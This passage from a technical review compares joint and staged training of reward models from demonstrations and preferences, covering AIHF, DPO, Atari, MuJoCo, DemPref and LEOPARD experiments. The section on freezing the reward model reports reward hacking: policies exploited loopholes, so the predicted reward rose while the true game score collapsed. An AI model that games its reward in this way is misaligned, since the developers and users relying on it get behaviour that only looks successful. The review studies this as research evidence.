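AIHF leads DPO by 1.6 points, but more than half of that lead comes from TruthfulQA, and on the other five tests it leads by 0.8 points. Direct AIHF's entire lead over DPO comes from TruthfulQA, since the two are level on the rest. The three versions of AIHF are within half a point of one another. The table gives only one score per method and no measure of the variation between runs, so their order could easily change if someone repeated the training.

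These tests also measure something different from the stated goal. Most are multiple-choice, so they reveal little about whether people would like a model's replies. A policy could become much more helpful without scoring higher on MMLU, or score higher on TruthfulQA for reasons unrelated to human preferences.

### Problems with the 7B baselines

Li and colleagues call zephyr-7b-beta "the RLHF model", but its developers trained it with DPO. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), written by several of AIHF's developers, cites zephyr-7b-beta as a model that benefited from DPO. The 7B table therefore doesn't include the method AIHF is meant to replace, a staged pipeline with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

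The zephyr result gives an idea of how much training settings matter. Its developers trained the same SFT model with DPO on UltraFeedback, and the resulting model scores 61.68, while Li and colleagues' own DPO model scores 63.19. This 1.5-point gap between two models trained with the same basic method is almost as large as AIHF's lead over DPO.

The comparison with DPO also doesn't isolate the effect of training the reward model on demonstrations, because AIHF trained its policy with online DPO on newly generated answers, while the DPO baseline learned only from the fixed UltraFeedback pairs. Newly generated answers can help even without demonstrations, as in the theoretical case that Shi and colleagues constructed. Separating the two effects would require running online DPO with a reward model trained only on comparisons, which is AIHF with the demonstration weight w1 set to zero.

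Direct AIHF is easier to compare with DPO because neither method generates new answers during training. The main intended difference is that Direct AIHF adds an SFT term. Li and colleagues tried three weights for this term, and the smallest gave the best result.

| Demonstration weight w1 | Average of six | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.46 | 57.55 | 36.61 |
| 0.001 | 63.80 | 58.73 | 36.84 |
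| 0.0001 | 64.28 | 60.03 | 39.80 |
| DPO baseline (no SFT term) | 63.19 | 53.17 | 39.20 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the improvement is robust to the choice of weight, and all three averages do exceed DPO's. But Direct AIHF becomes more like DPO as w1 falls, so its TruthfulQA score should eventually approach 53, whereas it actually rises to 60.

Either the score drops sharply when w1 falls below 0.0001, or the DPO baseline differed in some other setting, such as learning rate or training length. The second explanation seems more likely. A run with w1 set to zero and everything else unchanged would show which is right. Until someone reports such a run, Direct AIHF's 1.1-point lead over DPO is weak evidence that demonstrations helped.

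The starting model had already been trained on UltraChat, so the joint methods reused demonstrations it had seen. The test is therefore relevant to developers who want to get more from their existing SFT data. It is also a hard test for joint training, and new demonstrations might help more.

### What demonstrations add to the reward model

Li and colleagues also tested their 7B reward models on the original RewardBench, where a model must score the better of two answers higher and random guessing gives 50%. For comparison, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, started from the same SFT model but learned a reward from UltraChat demonstrations alone. In each round, they trained a reward model to prefer the UltraChat answer to the current policy's answer, then trained the policy on that reward.

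| Data used to train the reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 95.11 | 56.58 | 63.69 | 69.22 | 71.15 |
| Comparisons and demonstrations (AIHF) | 94.41 | 55.37 | 63.98 | 76.75 | 72.63 |
| Demonstrations, first round | 83.38 | 58.55 | 50.16 | 81.70 | 68.45 |
| Demonstrations, second round | 79.61 | 62.72 | 48.92 | 87.88 | 69.78 |
| None (the SFT model's log-probabilities) | 37.29 | 50.11 | 62.15 | 74.08 | 55.91 |

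Adding demonstrations to the comparisons raised the average by 1.5 points. Reasoning improved by 7.5 points, which alone would have raised the average by 1.9. Both chat scores fell slightly, and safety barely changed.

Reasoning was also the strongest category for the reward learned from demonstrations alone, so the demonstrations probably caused AIHF's gain there. It is less clear what the reward model learned from them. The SFT model's log-probabilities rank 74% of the reasoning pairs correctly without any reward training, so a reward model might do well in this category partly by favouring text that resembles its training data.

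The reward model learned from demonstrations alone fell to about 49% on safety, no better than guessing. AIHF's reward model scored 64%, presumably because it also learned from comparisons. In discussing earlier work, Li and colleagues warn that demonstrations can't reveal precise preferences when a system must separate permissible actions from impermissible ones. For instance, an expert's polite answer to a harmless question doesn't show which requests the expert would refuse.

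The RewardBench result is better evidence for pooling than for alternating updates. Zeng and colleagues report that they trained the reward model labeled AIHF on pooled demonstrations and comparisons, using the base model's answers as the rejected responses to the demonstrations. The 1.5-point gain therefore doesn't require updating the reward model as the policy changes.

### Whether a learned reward improves on SFT

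Experiments without comparisons address a narrower question: can a reward extract something from demonstrations that SFT misses? Li, Li and colleagues give a small example in which a model initially writes three answers equally often and the only demonstration shows the third. SFT run to completion always writes the third answer. If the learned reward must stay between 0 and some limit R, the best policy writes it with probability

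e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β))

With R/β at 2, this is 79%, leaving about 11% for each of the other answers. The limit on the reward keeps the policy from losing everything the original model could do. Without a limit, the policy would end up the same as the one SFT produces.

They also trained models on only the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH and measured the probabilities these models gave to both answers in unseen pairs. The SFT model gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. Both their reward-based methods favoured the preferred answer, although their training data included no rejected answers. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, reward learning raised a model's average from 59.47 to 61.03.

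Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested joint training on summaries of Reddit posts. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, already trained with RLHF, wrote 10,000 summaries as demonstrations for a policy with 1 billion parameters. After SFT, GPT-4o preferred the small model's summary to the large model's 24% of the time. Alternating reward and policy training raised this to 33%. The reward model's accuracy on separate human comparisons also improved over the rounds.

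The paper presents this as alignment without explicit human preferences, but the large model had learned from human preferences before it wrote the demonstrations. The experiment shows that a small model can recover some of that preference information from finished summaries. It doesn't show that ordinary human writing would work as well. The small model also remained clearly worse than the large model, so the large model's demonstrations stayed useful throughout training.

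Their leaderboard results can be roughly compared with AIHF's, because both papers used online DPO, the same starting model and UltraChat. The six-test averages can't be compared because the two papers score ARC differently, but the other five tests use the same scoring.

| Method | Data | Average without ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | UltraChat (SFT) | 60.4 |
| Reward learning, two rounds | Demonstrations | 62.9 |
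| DPO | Comparisons | 63.3 |
| AIHF | Both | 64.9 |

Reward learning added 2.4 points using conversations that the starting model had already been trained on, so SFT had left some of their benefit unused. The 2-point difference between this method and AIHF estimates how much comparisons add to demonstrations, though the training runs may have differed in other ways. It is harder to estimate how much demonstrations add to comparisons because the DPO baseline was offline.

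The second round of reward learning raised the six-test average from 61.7 to 62.8 and the RewardBench average from 68.5 to 69.8. These gains somewhat support refitting the reward as the policy changes, but the second round also gave both models more training. A fair test would use the same amount of computation to train a policy with a fixed reward.

### Recognising the source of an answer

A reward model that learns to tell demonstrations from policy responses may pick up differences in style. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) tested this concern in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, the workshop version of *Inverse-RLignment* (2024). They used GPT-4's answers to Anthropic-HH prompts as demonstrations to train GPT-2 on harmlessness and Gemma 2B on helpfulness. OpenAI's content filter blocked about 40% of the harmlessness prompts, so the demonstrations probably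 lacked many of the hardest cases.

They then compared several ways of choosing the good and bad examples for a reward model. The obvious choice is to treat GPT-4's answers as good and the trained model's own answers as bad, but GPT-4's answers are easy to recognise by their characteristic wording and formatting.

Sun and van der Schaar instead used answers from the SFT model as good examples and answers from the original model as bad ones. Both sets come from the same underlying model, so they differ in fewer irrelevant ways. In best-of-n sampling, the resulting reward model did better than those trained directly on GPT-4's answers. The table shows how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the answers this reward model selected.

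| Task | Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | SFT model | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Harmlessness | Best-of-n with a preference-trained reward | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Helpfulness | SFT model | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Helpfulness | Best-of-n with a preference-trained reward | 32% | 30% | 38% |

A reward trained without human comparisons performed about as well as one trained on them. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. The researchers also didn't train policies on these rewards, and reinforcement learning might have exposed errors that best-of-n sampling didn't.

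These results are a reason for concern about AIHF, which contrasts demonstrations with the policy's own answers, the pairing that did worse here. Refitting the reward may remove some stylistic cues once the policy has copied them, but by then the policy will have spent part of its training copying them. A developer could reduce the problem by having the SFT model rewrite the demonstrations, if it can do so without making them worse.

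Wiliński and colleagues also found a large gap between recognising a source and judging quality. Their method, PARED, scores an answer using features that include its length and a larger model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They fitted one reward to answers for adults and another to answers for children. A random GPT-5.1 demonstration received a higher reward than a random answer from the open model GPT-OSS-20B in 83% of comparisons for adults and 91% for children.

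Yet when the researchers used the same rewards to choose the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, the chosen answer beat a random alternative in only 58% of decided cases. They suspect the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much. Whatever the cause, a reward model that accurately separates demonstrations from model answers may not be able to improve the model.

PARED did better in reinforcement learning, where it kept refitting the reward to the policy's latest answers. The tests used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained policy with the original model. With 4,000 demonstrations, the win rate was 79% after SFT and 86% when PARED followed SFT. With 500 demonstrations, the win rates were 58% and 66%. In a similar experiment with Gemma 3-4B, the win rate rose from 50% to 62%.

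Some of this improvement could have come from the larger model's ratings, which supply information beyond the demonstrations. To check, Wiliński and colleagues trained the SFT policy to maximise the ratings directly. This lowered its win rate to 74%, so learning how the demonstrations combined these qualities did help. DPO after SFT, with demonstrations preferred over the model's saved answers, reached 82%. PARED's lead over DPO is smaller and less certain, since their confidence intervals overlap slightly. Without SFT first, PARED reached only 72%, which suggests the learned reward works better after SFT than in place of it.

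### Newer systems that train both models together

Several systems from 2025 update the policy and the reward in the same training run, but most replace AIHF's demonstration term. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one network as both policy and reward model. The method converts preference pairs, reasoning problems with checkable answers and open-ended instructions into a common text format, then trains the network on all of them with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt.

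With Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, an automated test of instruction following, compared with 42.2 for a baseline that used a separate reward model. Its average on reasoning tests was 35.7, compared with 32.7 for the baseline. As a judge, the combined network scored 85.2 on RewardBench, and the separate reward model scored 83.6. These results are encouraging for training the reward and policy together, but URPO also merges the two networks and their training data, so the gains may not come from updating the reward.

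*Cooper* (2025) keeps the reward model and the policy as separate networks and updates both in every training step. Its reward model takes a reference answer as input along with the policy's answer. The reference answer resembles a demonstration, but the reward model requires it for every answer it scores, unlike the demonstrations in AIHF. This suits mathematics problems with known solutions better than open-ended conversation, where many good answers may look nothing like the reference.

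According to *SPARK* (2025), Cooper also has an external assistant generate new preference data for training its reward model. If the assistant judges well, these data could correct errors in the policy's latest answers even after the policy has surpassed its demonstrators. AIHF has no source of new labels. SPARK itself, like URPO, uses a single network as both the policy and the reward model, and it needs neither preference labels nor an external reward model.

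Wiliński and colleagues describe two other methods that are closer to AIHF's use of demonstrations. RARO (2025) jointly trains a policy and a critic on pairs of expert and policy answers. VARL (2026) combines a discriminator for demonstrations with verifiable rewards. The demonstrations in VARL help preserve qualities that the verifier can't check, and make it harder for the policy to exploit the verifier's mistakes. This combination may suit current training pipelines, in which programs already check much of the work.

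Unlike AIHF, none of these systems fits a single reward to both expert demonstrations and human comparisons. The evidence for that combination comes from AIHF's developers, whose published tests only cover models with up to 7 billion parameters. The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues shares five authors with the AIHF paper and repeats its RewardBench scores, so it isn't an independent replication.

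## Evidence from simulated control and robotics

In simulated control, researchers write the true reward themselves. They can hide it from the learning method, use it to label comparisons, and then score the trained policy with it. The chatbot experiments had no true reward, so other models evaluated the results. Training runs in simulated control also need little enough compute that researchers can repeat them many times.

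Much of this work uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. In its Hopper task, the true reward gives the one-legged robot a point for every step on which it stays upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stands still for a full 1,000-step run earns about 1,000 points, so anything above that comes from moving forward.

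Simulation also makes the problem easier. The demonstrations usually come from a policy trained on the true reward, and the same reward determines the comparisons. AIHF assumes that one reward explains both kinds of data, which is true by construction here. These tests therefore reveal little about what happens when experts and raters want different things.

### AIHF on three simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested AIHF on Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs. They used 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences and averaged the results over three runs. They compared AIHF with the staged pipeline and with inverse preference learning, which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, much as DPO does for text.

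The data came from saved versions of a policy at different stages of training. In Hopper, its average quality was as follows.

| Data | Average true return |
|---|---|
| Worse side of the comparisons | 2,345 |
| Better side of the comparisons | 3,025 |
| Demonstrations | 3,560 |

Li and colleagues report that AIHF outperformed the baselines, while the staged pipeline failed to improve on its starting policy. They plot the returns as learning curves without listing final values, so the results show which method did best more clearly than they show by how much.

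The choice of comparisons could explain the staged pipeline's failure. Its policy began by imitating demonstrations with a return of 3,560, but its reward model learned only from behaviour with returns of about 2,345 and 3,025. For robots that never fall, these returns correspond to speeds of about 2.6 metres per second for the demonstrations, and 1.3 and 2.0 for the compared behaviour. If the imitation worked well, reinforcement learning started with movements that were missing from the reward model's training data. A reward model could fit the comparisons by learning to reward speed, and it would then correctly score the expert highest. But it could fit them equally well by learning to recognise the posture of a robot moving at 2.0 metres per second, and it might then penalise the expert's posture.

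Comparisons of mediocre behaviour don't always lead to this failure. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) cites a 2019 method by Daniel Brown and colleagues that got good results by comparing parts of ranked demonstrations, even when the demonstrations were suboptimal. A staged pipeline might have done much better on Hopper with better-chosen comparisons, or with a few that included expert behaviour.

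The methods also started from different policies, the baselines from behaviour cloning and AIHF from a random policy. AIHF's lead therefore didn't come from a head start. But the random start gave its reward model more varied training data, because AIHF contrasted the demonstrations with everything from random movement to competent hopping. The staged reward model was trained on neither extreme. Since AIHF becomes the staged method when the demonstration weight w1 is zero, Li and colleagues could have removed this difference by starting both methods from the same policy and changing only w1.

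As in the language experiments, no baseline pools the demonstrations and comparisons without alternating between reward and policy updates. Such a baseline could label each demonstration as better than a trajectory from the comparisons. In Hopper, this label would usually be right even for the preferred trajectories, since the demonstrations average 535 points more. If a policy trained on this pooled data performed as well as AIHF's, the alternating updates would be unnecessary on these tasks.

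If Li and colleagues counted their data in time steps, the 10,000 demonstrations amount to only about ten full Hopper runs. Behaviour cloning can struggle with so few, which would make the baselines' starting policy weak as well.

### Demonstrations in nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), published six years before AIHF, better separates the effect of the data from the effect of alternation. It alternated between training a reward model and a policy on nine video games. The policy first imitated a human expert's play, and an extra term in its loss kept it close to the expert's actions afterwards. The reward model rated what was on the screen, with the game's score blanked out.

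In most runs, a program with access to the true score compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, of which 500 came before reinforcement learning began and the rest used clips of the policy's latest play. Each run lasted 50 million steps, and the researchers repeated each experiment three times.

The demonstrations trained only the policy in one condition and also trained the reward model in another. For the second, Ibarz and colleagues paired every clip in the first batch of comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 pairs to the full schedule, or 13% of the final total. Both conditions used alternating updates, so the difference between them comes from adding demonstrations to the reward model's data.

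The added pairs helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring. The policy may rarely reach the places that matter in these games, so the reward model can't learn from the ordinary comparisons that reaching them is good. In Private Eye, training with preferences made the policy much worse than plain imitation unless the reward model also learned from the demonstrations. The added pairs made no significant difference in most of the other games. Performance in Breakout got worse because the demonstrator never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind them.

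The next table compares the demonstrator's average score with the scores of policies trained on either the learned reward, including the added pairs, or the true reward. Both kinds of policy also learned from the demonstrations.

| Game | Demonstrator | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
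| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |

In the last three games, the policy's average score exceeded the demonstrator's, so labelling demonstrations as better than the policy's latest clips would often have been wrong. Ibarz and colleagues limited this risk by pairing demonstrations only with clips from the initial policy.

Demonstrations also held the policy back in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly. Gradually removing the imitation term from the policy's loss improved the Enduro score but lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge. This suggests that no single schedule for the influence of demonstrations suits every task, although the imitation term differs from AIHF's w1, which acts on the reward.

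Ibarz and colleagues also found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They estimate that people can label 750 comparisons an hour, so 6,800 take about nine hours, while the demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game at normal playing speed. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, already helped significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set. However, most of the saving may have come from giving the policy a good start, which a staged pipeline also does.

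### What happened when the reward stopped changing

To test whether the reward model needs to keep changing, Ibarz and colleagues took the final reward model from their best run of each game, froze it and trained a new policy against it. The new policy never did significantly better than the original run, even though it had a fully trained reward model from the first step, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new policies found loopholes in the reward model, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

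This is overoptimisation, also known as reward hacking, and it's good evidence for alternation. In the original runs, a loophole appeared in the policy's clips once the policy used it often enough. The program that labelled the comparisons then marked those clips as worse, and the next update lowered their reward. Scores sometimes fell for a while during these runs too, especially with noisy labels, but hacking persisted only when the reward was frozen.

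AIHF alternates between training the reward model and the policy but collects no new labels, so these results only partly support it. Penalising behaviour unlike the demonstrations might work well in Montezuma's Revenge, where the expert scored over ten times as much as the trained policy, but it would be unreliable in Enduro, where behaviour unlike the demonstrations was often better. Ibarz and colleagues didn't test this penalty, because they added no demonstration pairs after the first batch.

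They did test real people as raters, which Li and colleagues didn't do with their robots. Contractors with no reinforcement learning experience labelled clips for policies that had also learned from the demonstrations. The results were similar to those with automatic labels in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' labels were mistakes, which did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge. A larger problem was that the contractors sometimes rewarded something other than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which doesn't lower the game's score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile because it led to an easy hit after the restart. A simulated rater never makes this kind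 of mistake, so experiments that rely on one probably overestimate how well preference learning works with people.

### Robot arms with linear rewards

Demonstrations can also improve a reward when no policy is training alongside it. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presented DemPref, a method for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a robot arm reaching towards a goal, the method only has to learn three weights, one each for the gripper's distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle.

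DemPref keeps a probability for each possible set of weights w. It first updates these probabilities using the demonstrations:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) · exp(β_D · w · Φ)

Here Φ is the total of each feature over all the demonstrations, and β_D is larger when the demonstrators are more reliable. The robot then shows a person pairs of trajectories, and each answer multiplies the probability of w by the chance that someone with those weights would give that answer. If a demonstration makes one set of weights three times as likely as another, and two answers each double that ratio, the ratio ends at 12 to 1 regardless of the order of these three pieces of evidence.

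The data arrives in stages, but the method pools it into a single estimate of the reward, which the staged pipeline does not do. It multiplies the probabilities of candidate rewards, which corresponds to adding the two log-likelihoods in AIHF.

DemPref's formula for demonstrations leaves out the normalising constant Z, so DemPref can finish learning the reward before it trains a policy. Z depends on the reward, and in AIHF its gradient brings the policy's own behaviour into the update. The drawback of leaving out Z is that a demonstration raises the weight of any feature on which it scores highly, even if every other trajectory scores just as highly.

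In simulation, Palan and colleagues measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. The table shows how many answers the method needed to reach the same accuracy with and without a demonstration, averaged over eight runs.

| Task | Answers with one demonstration | Answers with none |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
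| Reaching with an arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration was therefore worth between 10 and 25 comparisons. The theory of joint training doesn't provide such a ratio. This one applies to rewards with three or four weights and to questions that the robot chooses for their usefulness, and it can't be carried over to a neural network with thousands of parameters.

On the arm task, three demonstrations worked worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations' lower quality, since good ones are harder to produce for the arm. Several poor demonstrations make the method more confident in the wrong weights, and the person's answers then have to overcome that confidence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a longer paper on the same method, cites evidence that demonstrations can be biased, because people prefer an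 autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

Palan and colleagues also tested a variant, called iterated correction, that doesn't assume the demonstration is best. Each question includes the demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the person ranks all three. If a new trajectory ranks first, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. With a poor initial demonstration, 10 such questions were as effective as about 20 ordinary ones in the spacecraft task and far more than 25 in the driving task. With a good one, they were as effective as about 15 and 20, respectively. A similar step could address a weakness in AIHF, which has no way to detect when its policy has become better than its demonstrators.

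Finally, 15 people trained a physical robot arm with both DemPref and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. They gave five demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning, and one demonstration and 15 answers for DemPref, because simulations had suggested that these amounts would produce similarly accurate rewards. Significantly more people preferred the DemPref robot's performance (p = 0.02). With demonstrations alone, the learned reward often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, so the arm sometimes didn't reach for the goal when the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training.

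Many participants had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, which probably made the demonstrations poor. Participants didn't find DemPref any easier to use, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to produce each question. The study shows that preferences can correct a reward learned from poor demonstrations. It didn't include a robot trained on preferences alone, so it can't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

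### LEOPARD and ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues (2025) combined demonstrations and preferences in a neural reward model with a method called LEOPARD. It resembles the Bradley-Terry version of AIHF, but it compares each demonstration with many of the policy's trajectories at once. The model's probability that demonstration d comes first is

exp(R(d)) / [exp(R(d)) + sum of exp(R(a)) over the policy's trajectories a]

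where R is the total reward of a trajectory. If the demonstration scores 2 and three policy trajectories score 0, this is 71%, compared with 88% against a single trajectory. The policy's older trajectories stay in the data, so the reward model keeps learning that they are worse than the demonstrations. LEOPARD can also learn from rankings among the demonstrations and from examples of bad behaviour.

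The researchers tested LEOPARD on two MuJoCo robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, and on two simpler tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking along a cliff. They simulated all the human feedback and ran each experiment 16 times. The staged baseline used DeepIRL to learn a reward from demonstrations, then fine-tuned that reward on preferences. It trained the reward model on demonstrations and alternated between reward and policy updates in both stages, unlike the usual pipeline for language models. It therefore differs from LEOPARD mainly in learning from the two kinds of data one after the other.

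The table gives the average true reward at the end of training, with standard errors. The baseline results are from the best of four training settings. The last column shows DeepIRL without preferences but with twice as many demonstrations.

| Task | LEOPARD | DeepIRL, then preferences | DeepIRL only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,650 ± 386 | 1,540 ± 374 | 1,790 ± 162 |
| Cliff walking | 670 ± 116 | 1 ± 163 | 849 ± 102 |
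| Spacecraft | −140 ± 50 | −1,720 ± 548 | −159 ± 18 |
| Ant | 2,630 ± 322 | −766 ± 216 | 1,780 ± 399 |

On all four tasks, LEOPARD beat the staged baseline by a wide margin and also beat a third method, adversarial imitation learning with preferences. The cliff-walking averages exclude two of LEOPARD's 16 runs and seven of the staged baseline's 16 because their rewards were extremely low, so the staged baseline was even less reliable there than the table suggests.

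But the staged baseline may have been weak. It scored below DeepIRL alone on every task, so replacing half of the demonstrations with preferences made it worse. Brown and colleagues suggest that a reward model can forget what it learned from demonstrations when it then trains only on preferences. That would be a reason to use demonstrations and preferences together throughout training, and a developer could test this explanation by keeping some demonstration pairs in the second stage. Poor settings for the second stage could also have caused the decline.

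LEOPARD had other advantages. It used the rankings among demonstrations, which the baselines couldn't use. It penalised abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next and stopped training the reward model when the loss levelled off. These features may explain much of its lead, because LEOPARD did well even with only one kind of feedback. The next table compares the full amount of preferences, the full amount of demonstrations, and half of each.

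| Task | Preferences | Demonstrations | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 |
| Cliff walking | −252 | 580 | 670 |
| Spacecraft | −163 | −34 | −140 |
| Ant | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 |

On HalfCheetah, LEOPARD scored about three times as much as the staged baseline even when it was given only preferences or only demonstrations, so most of its lead there can't come from combining them. Mixing the two beat demonstrations alone on two tasks and did worse on the other two, but most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah, cliff walking and Ant, the mixture was never far behind the best choice, which is useful when a developer doesn't know in advance which kind of feedback will work better.

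These amounts also weren't matched for human effort. Brown and colleagues set each full amount to what LEOPARD needed to do moderately well on that task. An expert demonstration of a walking robot might take far longer to produce than a set of comparisons, or nobody might be able to produce one.

### Control studies from 2026

Recent control research doesn't seem to include a direct comparison of joint and staged training on the same data. *LEMUR* (2026) comes fairly close with a staged baseline, MORAL, which earlier researchers had tested only in simple grid worlds. MORAL learns a separate reward from each of two teachers' demonstrations, freezes both rewards, and then uses preferences to weight them. For example, if one teacher values speed and the other values saving energy, the preferences can set the balance between speed and energy but can't correct a mistake within either reward.

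The LEMUR paper moves MORAL to MuJoCo, gives it the same number of environment steps as LEMUR and upgrades its policy optimiser to make the comparison fairer. However, LEMUR learns its rewards from preferences while MORAL learns them from demonstrations, so a difference in their results could come from the data rather than from training in stages.

Other researchers use no demonstrations. *MAPL* (2026) trained policies for four-legged robots with a reward model that learned only from a language model's rankings of the robots' behaviour. The objectives were written in ordinary language. On flat ground, uneven terrain, stairs and obstacle courses, the policies did at least as well as ones trained on rewards designed by experts. Because a language model can supply comparisons so easily, a shortage of comparisons is a weaker reason to collect demonstrations, at least for tasks that the model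 can judge reliably.

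## Choosing between a better staged pipeline and joint training

Joint training helps when the reward model was trained on too little behaviour like the demonstrations, or too little of what the policy now does. Reward models also go wrong in other ways, which simpler changes to the staged pipeline often address more directly.

| Fault in the reward model | Change to the staged pipeline | What joint training would add |
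|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Synthetic comparisons, or better-chosen ones | Information from demonstrations, if experts and raters agree |
| New preferences overwrite old ones | Training only a few added parameters | Little |
| Extreme or noisy scores | Regularisation, softened labels, an ensemble | Little, and its rewards can grow without limit |
| Comparisons unlike the policy's answers | New comparisons of the policy's own answers | A contrast with demonstrations, without new labels |
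| No compared answer as good as the demonstrations | Demonstrations added once to the reward data | The same contrast, repeated as the policy changes |

### Getting more out of a few comparisons

LENS, which Tao and colleagues used to generate more comparisons from an initial 1,000, alters a language model's internal representation of each answer instead of writing new text. A variational autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, reduces each representation to 16 numbers. LENS adds a little noise to these numbers, keeps the most plausible results and expands them into new representations.

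To test each reward model, the researchers had it pick the best of 16 answers to each Anthropic-HH prompt, and a stronger reward model scored the chosen answers. The columns show how much each method enlarged the original data.

| Method | Original data | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |
| Full-sized reward model, extra answers written as text | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
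| Noise added without the autoencoder | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |

At eight times the data, LENS took 0.4 hours on one GPU, compared with 5.2 hours for the text-based method. With only 100 original comparisons, using LENS to enlarge the data fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. But the copies stay close to their originals, so they share the gaps in the original data. If every preferred answer is both better and longer, nearly every copy will be too, and the reward model still can't learn whether people prefer these answers because they are better or because they are longer.

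Asking people about different pairs can resolve that ambiguity. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a probability distribution over possible reward models, draw 100 models from it and request the comparison that should best tell them apart. The expected information in a comparison is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

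Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for an even split. In the earlier example, one reward model rewards only quality and the other only length. On an ordinary pair, both predict that people will choose the better, longer answer 88% of the time, so the label gives no information about which model is right. When the worse answer is three units longer, the quality model predicts that people will choose it 12% of the time and the length model predicts 99.8%, so the label gives about 0.71 bits of information. Looking only for uncertain predictions wouldn't work, because when both models predict 50%, uncertainty is at its highest but the label still can't show which model is right.

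A full distribution over a network's weights needs a number for every pair of weights, which is 25 million for a network with 5,000 weights. Zhou and Biyik track only 200 directions in which the weights can move, so they need only 40,000 numbers. They find these directions from a short initial training run.

Zhou and Biyik tested their method on 12 simulated control tasks with small networks and 60 comparisons per task, labelled by the true reward. Their method predicted new preferences at least as well as four other ways of tracking uncertainty, and ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks. However, the policies were about equally good whichever method chose the comparisons. With labels from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted preferences well, and Zhou and Biyik designed theirs for a single annotator. They also leave open whether it would work for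 reward models the size of a language model. A developer can expect to save some labels this way, but has less reason to expect a better policy.

When a developer already has a good reward model and wants to change one aspect of it, retraining the whole network on a few hundred new comparisons can erase what it learned earlier. *FLoRA* freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the original matrix has 65,536 numbers. The correction is the product of a 256 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 256 matrix, which together have 8,192 numbers. One of these two matrices starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives exactly the same rewards as the original.

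In a simulated button-pressing task with 200 new comparisons, the robot's return on the original task was 1,044 with FLoRA and 210 with ordinary fine-tuning. FLoRA also satisfied the new preference better. In a drawer-closing task with the same number of comparisons, FLoRA kept more of the original skill, but ordinary fine-tuning satisfied the new preference much better. On a physical four-legged robot that had to follow a person while staying on one side, FLoRA succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts and fine-tuning in 10%.

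In the LEOPARD experiments, Brown and colleagues suspected that the staged baseline's reward model lost what it had learned from demonstrations when it was trained on preferences. If they were right, a correction of this kind might have fixed the staged method. But such a correction suits small changes and can't make up for a reward model that was poor to begin with.

### Extreme scores and noisy labels

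Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

λ · (average reward over all answers in the batch)²

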